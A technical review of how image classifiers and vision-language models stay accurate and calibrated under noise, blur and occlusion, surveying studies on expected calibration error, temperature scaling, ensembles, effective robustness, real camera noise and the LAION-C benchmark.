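Overall accuracy drops from 80% to 40%, but average confidence drops only from 82% to 65%, so the expected calibration error (ECE) rises from 2 to 25 points. A system that accepts the more confident half of the pictures makes 4 mistakes on the clean ones and 23 on the noisy ones, where an operator would expect 10 from its confidence of 80%.

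A classifier can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. For example, a classifier that gives every picture a confidence equal to its overall accuracy has an ECE of zero. AUROC measures this separation. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. ECE also depends on the number of bins. In one comparison by Minderer and colleagues, changing that number changed whether more accurate networks looked better or worse calibrated than less accurate ones, because small bins add chance fluctuations to the error.

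Much of the current interest in calibration goes back to Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, who found that the networks of the time were poorly calibrated, unlike those of a decade earlier. They recommended a simple remedy called temperature scaling, which divides every class score zₖ by one number T before the softmax:

pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

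A temperature T above 1 lowers confidence, and a T below 1 raises it. The order of the classes stays the same, so the predicted label doesn't change. Researchers choose T using labelled images held out from training.

### The 2019 comparison on corrupted pictures

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) tested whether classifiers stay calibrated on corrupted images. They trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, then measured accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) on 16 types of corruption at the five severities of CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, or 80 corrupted test sets per dataset.

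The study compared ordinary softmax confidence with several alternatives, including temperature scaling, with the temperature chosen on clean pictures. Dropout switches off random internal signals and averages the probabilities from many runs on the same picture. The ensemble averages the probabilities of ten networks trained from different random starting weights. Stochastic variational inference (SVI) learns a distribution for each weight instead of a single value, and averages over weights drawn from these distributions. The study also tested versions of dropout and SVI that need less computation because they act only on the last layer. Full SVI has no ImageNet result because it was hard to get working on that dataset.

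Accuracy and calibration worsened with severity for every method. The table summarises ECE over the 80 corrupted sets.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 12.7% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Dropout | 3.4% | 17.4% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Dropout, last layer only | 13.6% | 29.2% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
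| SVI | 6.4% | 18.7% | – | – |
| SVI, last layer only | 13.5% | 27.5% | 10.6% | 14.8% |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.7% | 11.0% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

Temperature scaling did well only under mild damage. On CIFAR-10 its lower quartile was 2.2%, better than the ensemble's 3.1%, but its upper quartile was 18.0%, worse than the ensemble's 11.0%. A researcher who compared the two on nearly clean images could therefore pick the one that does worse under heavier damage.

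Ensembles did best overall, but ten networks need ten times the computation and storage of one. Ovadia and colleagues found that five networks gave most of the benefit. They also found that doubling the number of filters in a single network did not improve its calibration under medium or strong corruption, so an ensemble's extra size did not seem to explain its advantage.

The methods ranked differently on MNIST, where the researchers rotated or shifted the digits. SVI had the lowest accuracy on unaltered digits but gave the best probabilities when the digits were strongly rotated or shifted. Results on such a small dataset are therefore a poor guide to larger ones.

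### Why calibration on clean pictures does not carry over

Temperature scaling divides a classifier's scores by a fixed number T before converting them to confidence, but noise changes how often answers with a given score are right. Suppose a two-class classifier scores one class 2 points higher than the other. With T = 1, its confidence is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88%. If such answers are right 88% of the time on clean pictures, T = 1 is correct. If they are right only 60% of the time on noisy pictures, T would have to be about 4.9, and that value can't be estimated from clean pictures.

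One way to correct a classifier's confidence is to calibrate it on corrupted images. *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift* (2021) does this for the models of Ovadia and colleagues. The type of corruption in the calibration images hardly mattered on CIFAR-10 but mattered more on ImageNet, particularly at high severities, so the method works best when the user can roughly anticipate the corruption.

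Temperature scaling also does little to separate right answers from wrong ones, because it moves all confidences in the same direction. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) reports that temperature scaling consistently improved calibration on CIFAR-100 but did not bring selective classification closer to the ideal. Ensembles did, because they ranked the answers better.

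An ensemble's confidence can fall when its members disagree. If two networks give "dog" 90% and a third gives "cat" 90%, the ensemble's average for "dog" is at most about 63%. This helps if the members make different mistakes on noisy images but still agree on clean ones.

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, 2022) dispute that explanation. They found that disagreement among an ensemble's members did not contribute meaningfully to its uncertainty estimates on unfamiliar data, and that a single larger network could match those estimates. This seems to conflict with the 2019 finding that wider networks brought no improvement. One possible reason is that Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble with a single network of similar accuracy, whereas the wider networks of 2019 were no more accurate than the narrower ones under medium and strong corruption.

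### Calibration under noise alone

Averages over all corruption types understate the problem for noise, one of the most damaging types for an ordinary network. *Diverse Gaussian Noise Consistency Regularization for Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* reports noise results separately for CIFAR-10-C. An ordinary network had 94.3% accuracy and an ECE of 3.3% on clean pictures. Under impulse, shot and speckle noise, its accuracy averaged 60.3% and its ECE 29.3%. Most of that calibration error was overconfidence, so its average confidence must have been close to 90%. Accuracy therefore fell by 34 points, while confidence fell by only about 8.

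These averages leave out Gaussian noise because the paper's method trains on it. The ordinary network's accuracy under Gaussian noise was even lower, at 48.1%, so its calibration there was probably no better.

One method trains a network to give nearly the same probabilities for a clean picture and for copies with Gaussian noise of varying σ. This kept expected calibration error (ECE) at 5% or less under the other types of noise, mainly because accuracy stayed near 90%, which justified high confidence. The result is therefore little evidence of whether confidence would fall under noise strong enough to reduce accuracy despite the training.

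### Newer architectures

Two years after Ovadia and colleagues' study, Minderer and colleagues compared 180 models from 16 families. On ImageNet-C, calibration worsened as corruption became more severe, but it worsened more slowly for vision transformers and MLP-Mixer, neither of which relies on convolutions, than for the other families. Larger models were often slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones on clean images but better calibrated on strongly corrupted ones.

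They suspected that architecture was the main cause, partly because the amount of training data made little difference. Three copies of a small ResNet, pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images, had almost identical expected calibration errors (ECEs) on clean ImageNet after temperature scaling (1.85%, 1.82% and 1.85%).

Minderer and colleagues also examined whether a user should prefer the more accurate or the better calibrated of two models. They compared a large ResNet with a small one whose error rate was 8 points higher but whose ECE was 0.9 points lower. When both mistakes and withheld answers were penalized, the large model had the lower total penalty as long as it withheld no more than 70% of its answers. The images were clean, and the difference in calibration was small. The result might change with a gap of 20 or 30 points, which an ordinary network can have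 under noise.

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that three more recent models, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, were underconfident on clean ImageNet pictures. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time but had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 9.4%, compared with 3.8% for a less accurate vision transformer. As corruption grew more severe, ECE rose for the older models, which is the usual trend, but fell for the newer ones.

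This improvement occurs partly because two errors cancel. Corruption raises confidence relative to accuracy, so a model that starts out 10 points underconfident can become well calibrated when that shift reaches 10 points. If temperature scaling has already removed the underconfidence, the same corruption leaves the model 10 points overconfident. Hekler and colleagues saw this with EVA, where temperature scaling fitted on clean images increased ECE by 1.8 points at severity 4 and 3.4 points at severity 5. The same method had reduced ConvNeXt's ECE on clean images from 9.4% to 1.6%.

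The pattern also did not carry over to medical images. After the researchers adapted ConvNeXt and BEiT to photographs of skin lesions, the models' calibration again worsened as corruption lowered their accuracy. They conclude that the unusual ImageNet results come from training, particularly on very large sets of similar pictures, and not from architecture. This is stronger evidence against architecture as the main cause than the 2021 comparison of training sets was for it, because the researchers kept the same architectures and changed the task.

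Ensembles still improve calibration in recent networks. *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation* (2026) reports that one vision transformer's ECE rose from 4% to 10% on ImageNet-C, while an ensemble of four stayed at about 1–2%. A method that imitates an ensemble within one network did about as well with fewer computing resources.

### Models that answer in words

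Vision-language models give text answers to questions about pictures. Users can estimate such a model's confidence by asking it for a percentage or, if they have access to its internal probabilities, by averaging those it assigned to the words of its answer.

In *Know What You do Not Know*, Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025) tested the stated confidence of GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus, and reported the results for Gaussian noise separately. On everyday questions, accuracy fell as the noise grew, while stated confidence stayed fairly stable, mostly between 80% and 100%. Calibration worsened more under noise than under blur or JPEG compression, most steeply for Claude and Gemini. In one example, GPT-4 Vision correctly found a tag on a sheep's ear with 95% confidence, but at severity 2 it answered, also with 95% confidence, that nothing was unusual.

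The models sometimes declined to answer, though less often for noisy images than for blurred ones. They occasionally mistook noisy photographs for pointillist paintings, which consist of small coloured dots. The study left refusals out of both accuracy and ECE, so a model could improve its scores by declining the hardest pictures. The samples were small, with 36 everyday questions and 29 difficult ones, and all three models date from 2023 or 2024.

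*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) compares stated confidence with word probabilities on 100 photographs of food, each with four possible answers. The most damaging change reduced the brightness to 15% and added Gaussian noise. The accuracy of Qwen2-VL, a model with two billion weights, fell from 99% to 22%, slightly below chance, while its stated confidence fell by 3 points and its word probabilities by 6. Temperature scaling fitted on clean pictures worsened calibration, raising ECE from 65% to 76%. Because the test combined darkness with noise, the effect of each is unknown.

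When damage was milder or absent, Ferdous found that word probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones far better than stated confidence, with an AUROC of 0.92 against 0.49 on clean pictures. But at 99% accuracy there was only one error in 100, so both figures depend on a single photograph. Strong glare caused 13 errors and gives somewhat better evidence, with AUROCs of 0.91 and 0.69. On the dark, noisy pictures, which produced 78 errors, the AUROC of word probabilities was only 0.62.

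Word probabilities are not always informative, even on clean pictures. Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, found that a compressed version of Qwen2.5-VL with seven billion weights answered 55.6% of a set of everyday questions correctly, with a nearly constant confidence of 99.9%.

Confidence can also change while the answer stays the same. If a model gives the right option 80% on a clean picture and 40% on a noisy one, with 35% for the runner-up, accuracy does not register the loss. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, looked for such changes in 13 models under 19 types of corruption. For each answer they measured

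|1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0 − confidence|,

which is small for confident correct answers and for hesitant wrong ones. Mild corruption sometimes raised accuracy while making the probabilities less reliable, because a few wrong answers became right by a narrow margin while many right ones lost support. The researchers deliberately chose 849 questions whose answers were sensitive to corruption, so the study shows that this happens but not how often it would in ordinary use.

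### Confidence when something covers the object

Researchers have studied calibration much less under occlusion than under noise. Under occlusion, the ideal confidence is the probability of the label given only what remains visible. Covering a dog's head should therefore lower confidence if the rest of the body could belong to several breeds, and covering a patch of grass should barely change it.

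Training usually discourages confidence from falling with accuracy. A network shown a picture with a large square cut out still learns to give the original label with full confidence. *Soft Augmentation for Image Classification* instead lowers the target confidence as the alteration removes more of the picture. On the CIFAR datasets, this method gave a convolutional network the lowest ECE its authors knew of without correction after training. CutMix's mixed labels teach a network to divide its confidence between two objects, but don't teach it to express doubt about a hidden one.

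*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) gives six examples in which confidence did not respond to covering part of the image. Three vision-language models gave wrong answers to questions about visible objects or colours with over 99% confidence, and removing the relevant part of the image barely changed their output. A confidence threshold would accept all of these answers. The researchers chose the examples to illustrate the failure, so the examples don't indicate how common it is.

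*MissingBench-Verified* (2026) asked models whether a part of an object was clearly visible, hard to see or not visible. The models often reported an essential part as visible after the researchers had removed it. The models probably based their answers on what such objects usually look like.

### When the object is completely hidden

When the blank square in the CutMix test covers the whole picture, a network is right 0.1% of the time. If its confidence on the blank picture is 30%, its ECE is 29.9 points. The network is calibrated only if its confidence is 0.1%, which requires spreading the probability evenly over all 1,000 classes.

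An ordinary classifier has no label for images it can't identify, so it can indicate uncertainty only through low confidence. Networks often fail to give low confidence when none of their labels fits. When Ovadia and colleagues tested digit classifiers on pictures of letters, most methods still produced high confidence.

When a real object blocks the labelled one, a classifier can confidently and correctly identify the object in front and still be scored as confidently wrong. ECE on heavily covered images therefore reflects both network errors and labels that no longer apply. A fairer test would relabel these images by what is visible, or count a withheld answer as correct.

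For a model that answers in words, the right response depends on the question. *VB* (2026) distinguishes "visible" from "present" and allows a model to answer true, false or not at all. If a box hides a cat completely, the model should answer no to "Is a cat visible?", but if asked "Is there a cat behind the box?", it should say that the picture doesn't show whether there is one.

Occlusion is a common reason why a question about a picture can't be answered. Of the 926 unanswerable questions in *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026), 44% concerned something covered or otherwise not visible. *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026) measured the share of questions made unanswerable by occlusion that a model declined (recall) and the share of the questions it declined that were in fact unanswerable (precision). No model exceeded 55% on both. Some declined often but on the wrong questions, while others rarely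 declined.

The information needed to decline may still be present inside the model. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) contains 1,404 pairs of videos of simple physical events. In the second video of each pair, one change, such as hiding the decisive moment, makes the outcome impossible to determine. The benchmark scores models on whether they answer the first video correctly and decline to answer the second. The best of the 16 models tested scored 0.292 out of 1.

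A simple linear classifier trained on the models' internal signals predicted whether a question had an answer, with an AUROC of up to 0.91. Shifting one layer's signals along a particular direction made a model decline to answer more or less often, so these signals influence the answer. The models were about four times as likely to detect an impossibility described in the text as one caused by missing visual evidence.

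## Whether noise scores predict accuracy on new photographs

A noise test can directly measure how well a classifier works with a noisy camera. It can also be used to predict how the classifier will handle untested changes, such as a new city or an unfamiliar style of picture. This second use assumes that models that withstand synthetic noise better will also be more accurate on photographs from a new source. Large comparisons of ImageNet models give this assumption only limited support.

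### Separating robustness from accuracy

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions. The models included 78 with ordinary training, 86 with a technique meant to improve robustness, and 30 trained on much more data. The synthetic conditions included Gaussian noise and the other ImageNet-C corruptions, while the natural conditions used unmodified pictures. ImageNetV2 is a new test set collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure, and ObjectNet shows everyday objects in varied scenes. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 had mislabelled. ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust consist of video frames.

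More accurate models tend to do better on every test set, so a high score on new photographs doesn't show that a model is unusually robust. Taori and colleagues therefore subtract the accuracy that a model's clean accuracy would predict. They call the remainder effective robustness:

ρ = accuracy on the new set − β(clean accuracy).

The function β is a straight line fitted to the ordinary models' results after transforming each accuracy p to log(p/(1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. For example, one very large network trained on 300 million extra pictures had a clean accuracy of 88.3%. At that clean accuracy, the line predicts 79.7% on ImageNetV2. The network scored 80.8%, so its effective robustness was 1.1 points.

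A positive ρ is not enough to make a technique useful, because a technique that lowers clean accuracy also lowers the predicted accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy on the new set when the technique is applied to a model. One video test, on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, counts a frame as correct only if the model correctly labels it and all its near-identical neighbours. On this test, adversarially trained ResNet-50s were on average 4.3 points above the line but 8.5 points less accurate than the ordinary ResNet-50.

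Scores can be misleading when they aren't corrected for clean accuracy. An earlier study found correlations near 0.95 between accuracy on video frames and accuracy under colour corruptions. After making this correction, Taori and colleagues found correlations between about 0.1 and 0.5, although their more carefully checked videos may also explain some of the difference. One of their models, trained on pictures with altered colour saturation, lost 1 point under that corruption, while an ordinary model lost 12, but the two lost almost the same amount on video (18 and 19 points).

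### How far gains under noise carried over

The table shows the same study's results for three ResNet-50s trained for robustness and two ordinary networks. DeepAugment distorts training images by passing them through an image-processing network with altered weights.

| Network and training | Clean accuracy | Average accuracy under corruption | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
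| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1% | 42.1% | −0.36 |
| ResNet-50, Gaussian noise | 73.0% | 45.6% | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50, noise and three other corruptions | 72.7% | 51.8% | 0.05 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8% | 58.3% | −0.08 |
| ResNet-152, ordinary | 78.3% | 47.8% | 0.27 |

The ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix beat the ordinary ResNet-152 by more than 10 points under corruption. But the ResNet-152 was more accurate on ImageNetV2, because its clean accuracy was higher and it lay slightly further above the line. Training on Gaussian noise raised effective robustness by about half a point but lowered clean accuracy by 3 points, so the noise-trained network did worse on the new photographs.

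Taori and colleagues correlated effective robustness on each synthetic test with effective robustness on each natural test, across all the models that were not trained in the ordinary way. The video columns below are for ImageNet-Vid-Robust.

| Synthetic test | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | Single video frames | Worst of neighbouring frames | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.07 |
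| Shot noise | 0.07 | −0.01 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.06 |
| Defocus blur | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| Brightness | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Average of all corruptions | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.02 |

Scores under Gaussian noise barely predict accuracy on new photographs of ordinary objects. They do predict whether a model gives the same answer to nearly identical frames, probably because both tests depend on how the model responds to small changes in a picture. Scores under altered brightness best predict accuracy on ImageNetV2, but the relation does not seem to be causal. A ResNet-50 trained on images with altered brightness had an effective robustness of −0.28 on ImageNetV2, hardly different from the ordinary network's −0.36.

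The correlations for ImageNetV2 are low partly for a statistical reason. Clean accuracy accounts for nearly all the differences between ordinary models on that set, and every model in the study lies within about two points of the line relating clean accuracy to ImageNetV2 accuracy, so there is little left for a noise score to predict. The fit is looser on ObjectNet, but noise robustness was no more informative there than on ImageNetV2.

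Noise training did help on one natural set, raising a ResNet-50's accuracy by 4.0 points on single YouTube frames from YTBB-Robust. Training on JPEG compression raised it by 6.3 points. Video compression may explain these gains, but the study did not test that. Only training on more varied data helped on several natural sets, and it did so inconsistently. One network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes was 2.1 points above the ImageNetV2 line, while another trained on 300 million pictures was slightly below it.

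### Real blur, artwork and storefronts

Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, dispute the conclusion that synthetic tests predict little about performance under natural changes. They collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr and built ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 renditions of ImageNet objects, including paintings, toys and tattoos. They also used Google Street View pictures of storefronts to vary the country, year or camera while keeping the other two fixed. The table gives error rates for ResNet-50. The storefront networks were trained on pictures from North America.

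| Training | Synthetic blur | Real blur | Renditions | Storefronts in France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65% | 58.7% | 63.9% | 56.7% |
| Speckle noise | 62% | 56.9% | 62.1% | 57.4% |
| AugMix | 54% | 54.4% | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| DeepAugment | 55% | 54.2% | 57.8% | 59.1% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 45% | 51.7% | 53.2% | not tested |

Networks that handled synthetic blur better also handled real blur better, but by a smaller margin. Combining DeepAugment and AugMix lowered the error by 20 points on synthetic blur, 7 points on real blur, and almost 11 points on renditions. Better clean accuracy can't explain the gain on renditions, because the two networks had nearly equal error on ordinary photographs of the same classes (7.9% and 8.0%).

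The gains did not extend to photographs from a new country. Error on storefronts was roughly twice as high in France as in North America whatever the training, and speckle noise and DeepAugment made it slightly worse. The ordinary network's error rose only from 27.2% to 28.6% on photographs from an older camera, so there was little lost accuracy for any method to recover.

The benefit was also small on a set of clothing photographs. When something hid much of the garment, the ordinary network had a mean average precision of 41.2 out of 100. Training with Random Erasing, which erases rectangles from the images, raised this to 42.6, while training with speckle noise lowered it to 40.8. The small gain from Random Erasing fits the IRUO results, in which drawn boxes were a poor substitute for real occluders.

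The two studies' measurements conflict less than their conclusions. When Taori and colleagues added ImageNet-R to their comparison, the ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix was 10.2 points above the line, but it had no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. Training against corruptions therefore seems to help when new pictures differ in texture or fine detail, but not when they show different buildings or ordinary objects in new settings. Hendrycks and colleagues tested real blur but no photographs chosen for real sensor noise, so their positive result supports ImageNet-C's blurs more directly than its Gaussian noise.

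They also question ImageNetV2 itself. Accuracy falls by 11 to 14 points on it, but they cite an analysis that attributes most of this drop to a statistical bias in how its creators selected pictures. That analysis puts the corrected drop at 3.6 points. If that is right, robustness techniques had little real accuracy loss to recover on ImageNetV2.

*Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) reports that some selections of corruptions predict robustness to natural changes much better than others. If the average score over one set of corruptions predicts this robustness poorly, a better-chosen set may still predict it well.

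### Why Gaussian noise departs from the line

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended the study of these lines to more than 3,000 trained models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to vision transformers. It plotted Φ⁻¹(accuracy) on familiar data against Φ⁻¹(accuracy) on new data, where Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse of the normal distribution function. The R² of a fitted line is the share of the variation in the scores on new data that the line accounts for.

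| Training data | New test data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a repeat collection | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Synthetic fog | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | Changed brightness | 0.940 |
| Satellite photographs | Later years | 0.984 |
| Tissue samples | Another hospital | 0.40 |
| CIFAR-10 | Independent Gaussian noise | 0.44 |

Where the line fits well, training for longer or on more pictures from the same source moves a model along the line. The fit is among the poorest for Gaussian noise, so two networks with equal accuracy on clean images can differ widely in accuracy on noisy ones. The line can also fit poorly under natural changes, such as the change of hospital in the tissue samples. Models that were 95% accurate on images from familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is chance for that task, to 95% on images from the new one.

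Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory of when the line should hold. Suppose the pictures of two classes follow normal distributions with means μ and −μ and the same covariance Σ, and a linear classifier takes the sign of the weighted sum θᵀx. Its accuracy then satisfies

Φ⁻¹(accuracy) = θᵀμ / √(θᵀΣθ).

They first assume that the data vary equally in every direction. In the new data, the mean shrinks or grows by a factor α, the standard deviation changes by a factor γ, and the mean also moves in a random direction. In high dimensions that random move hardly affects any one classifier, which leaves

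Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy).

The factor α/γ is the same for every classifier, so all of them lie on one line.

Real pictures vary more in some directions than in others, and this is where Gaussian noise causes trouble. Independent noise with variance s² changes the first formula to

Φ⁻¹(accuracy in noise) = θᵀμ / √(θᵀΣθ + s²‖θ‖²).

The loss now depends on which features a classifier uses. Suppose one classifier relies on a coarse feature that averages 2 or −2, depending on the class, with a standard deviation of 1. Another relies on a fine feature that averages 0.2 or −0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Both are right 97.7% of the time on clean data. Independent noise with s = 0.2 lowers the first to 97.5% and the second to 81.4%. If the noise were instead scaled to each feature, with twice that feature's standard deviation, both would fall to 81.4%.

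To test this prediction, Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same covariance as CIFAR-10's pictures, which vary much more in broad areas of colour than in fine detail. R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93. However, the theory covers only linear classifiers, and the researchers do not know why many corruptions fit the line better on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C.

A noise score therefore adds information beyond clean accuracy, probably in part about how much a network relies on fine detail. This would help explain the mixed results on natural pictures, since blurry photographs and line drawings lack the usual fine detail, while the photographs in ImageNetV2 retain it.

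The theory allows for two other departures from the line. One occurs when the new data are chosen with the tested models in mind, as they were for ImageNet-A. Ordinary models less accurate than ResNet-50 score close to chance on ImageNet-A, while above that level each extra point on ImageNet comes with at least 8 more on ImageNet-A. The other occurs when extra training data contain information about how the new data differ. CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned web pictures, lies well above the line on all the natural ImageNet sets, but a collection that large may already include pictures like those in the tests.

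Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can reverse this relation, so that higher accuracy on familiar data goes with lower accuracy on new data.

### Tests since 2025

Recent comparisons are more favourable to synthetic tests, partly because they test something different. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) studied segmentation models, which label every pixel. They found a strong correlation between average scores on synthetic corruptions and average scores on real street scenes in bad weather and poor light.

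*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) reports the same relation separately for each corruption. Performance under synthetic snow correlated strongly with performance on the real scenes, but the correlation was weak for synthetic fog and brightness, even though the real scenes include fog and darkness. Both studies correlate raw performance rather than effective robustness, so much of the agreement may arise because some models are better overall. Both also concern segmentation, so the results may not apply to classifiers.

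*Bridging CLIP with DINO* (2026) tests a method that adapts CLIP to the images it receives. The paper tests it on synthetic corruptions and also on natural image sets, where it beat its strongest rival by 0.8 points on ImageNet-A, 1.1 on ImageNet-R and 1.7 on a set of sketches. Its smallest lead, 0.7 points, was on ImageNetV2, the set closest to ordinary ImageNet photographs. Less encouragingly, *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) reports that a version of CLIP designed for robustness scored 34.2% on ImageNet-A, below ordinary CLIP, while SigLIP 2 did better in nearly all the study's tests.

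Label errors add uncertainty to such comparisons. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) describes an audit of ImageNet-Hard, a collection of difficult pictures from several test sets. Two AI judges agreed that about 36% of the pictures taken from ObjectNet had the wrong label. The rate for ObjectNet as a whole is probably much lower, because selecting pictures that models get wrong also tends to select mislabeled ones. But as models become more accurate, wrong labels may account for a growing share of their remaining errors.

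### Noise from real cameras

When the pictures really will be noisy, a noise test doesn't need to predict anything else. It only needs noise like the camera's. ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise has the same strength everywhere before clipping, whereas a sensor's noise depends on brightness. *Reconstructing the Noise Manifold for Image Denoising* (2020) gives a standard model of a raw sensor reading x at a point with true brightness y:

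x ~ N(y, σᵣ² + σₛy).

The constant part σᵣ² is read noise, which comes from the electronics. The part that grows with brightness is shot noise. Both parameters differ between sensors and change with the ISO setting, which controls how much the camera amplifies the signal.

Cameras also apply gamma correction, which changes the noise again. It brightens dark areas, typically by raising each value to the power 1/2.2. Suppose that σᵣ² = 0.000004 and σₛ = 0.0004. Before gamma correction, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.005 in a dark area with y = 0.05 and 0.018 in a bright one with y = 0.8. Gamma correction more than doubles the noise in the dark area, to about 0.011, and halves it in the bright one, to about 0.009, so the dark area ends up slightly noisier.

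Cameras also remove noise, fill in missing colour values from neighbouring pixels and compress the result, so the noise in a finished photograph is no longer independent from pixel to pixel. It can also be very weak. *Camera simulation for robot simulation* (2022) estimates that the noise in its processed and reduced real images had a standard deviation of less than half the smallest step between colour values, which is under half a grey level on an 8-bit scale. ImageNet-C's mildest Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of about 20 grey levels. The benchmark's noise levels are therefore a better guide to very dark scenes or unprocessed sensor data than to ordinary daylight photographs.

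Whether noise depends on brightness may matter little for ranking models. In Taori and colleagues' comparison, shot noise and Gaussian noise had almost identical correlations with every natural set. Franceschi and colleagues tested noise that affects only nearly white pixels, and their theory still predicted a deep network's robustness fairly accurately. Links between neighbouring pixels may matter more, since JPEG compression removed most of the advantage that Ford and colleagues' network gained from training on noise.

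More realistic noise simulations are available. *Practical Noise Simulation for RGB Images* (2022) fits a noise model with constant and brightness-dependent parts to finished smartphone photographs, then uses it to generate new noise. *SNIC* (2025) stresses that such models need careful calibration, because sensors differ in how much noise they produce and at which stage. Realism can also change which weaknesses a test reveals. The corruptions in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (2022), which account for scene depth, expose different failures from ImageNet-C-style corruptions.

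Noise can also come from the camera. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) introduced ImageNet-ES, a set of 202,000 pictures taken with a real camera under varied lighting and camera settings. The paper reports that existing digital augmentations do not reproduce the changes in these pictures. According to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), the camera photographed objects shown on a monitor, and a later version of the set uses printed pictures under six kinds of lighting. Both sets combine three ISO values (250, 2,000 and 16,000) with three shutter speeds and three apertures.

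These pictures test a camera's whole behaviour, including its noise. Raising the ISO from 250 to 16,000 with the other settings unchanged amplifies the signal 64 times, which also makes the picture far brighter and may lose its highlights. To isolate noise, a tester could shorten the exposure time by the same factor, keep the scene and aperture fixed, and run the classifier on the camera's finished files.

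## LAION-C and models trained on web-scale data

Gaussian noise tests how well a model handles unfamiliar images only if the model was not trained on noisy ones. ResNet-50 was trained on about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, most of them clear. Many newer models are trained on hundreds of millions or billions of images collected from the web with little filtering. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) argues that these collections already contain noise, blur and compression damage, so ImageNet-C is no longer out of distribution for models trained on them. If so, a good ImageNet-C score such as DINOv3's could reflect exposure to similar damage during training as much as an ability to generalise.

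### Three kinds of evidence

Li and colleagues first searched LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned web pictures, for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related words. They easily found pictures that resemble the benchmark's noise, blur, weather and digital damage, but the search doesn't show how common such pictures are or how strong their noise is. Even if only one picture in 10,000 were noisy, the collection would contain 40,000 noisy pictures. That could still matter, because Mintun and colleagues found that a small share of similar examples can be enough to teach a network to tolerate a corruption.

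The second argument is that LAION-C is harder than ImageNet-C. Li and colleagues reduced ImageNet-C to the 16 broad classes used in LAION-C, their own benchmark, and compared model scores on the two. Scores on the reduced ImageNet-C were high and differed little between the better models, while scores on LAION-C were lower and much more spread out. But a test can be hard without being unfamiliar to the model. A photograph reduced to four pixels is hard to classify because it has lost its content, whether or not the model has seen such pictures before. LAION-C is also partly harder by design, because Li and colleagues chose distortions that challenged current models and set the strongest level so that either people or a ViT-B fell to chance.

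Their third measure, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), compares two sets of pictures through the features a network computes from them. If the features have means μ₁ and μ₂ and covariances Σ₁ and Σ₂, then

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½),

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. With a single feature, this is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Using features from a CLIP model, Li and colleagues measured an FID of about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C and about 70 between LAION and LAION-C.

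FID doesn't depend on whether a model labels the pictures correctly, so it avoids the main weakness of the second argument. However, it compares whole collections, and forty thousand noisy pictures would barely change the average of 400 million. FID could therefore be large even if a model had been trained on many examples of a corruption. A single FID for all of ImageNet-C also doesn't measure Gaussian noise separately.

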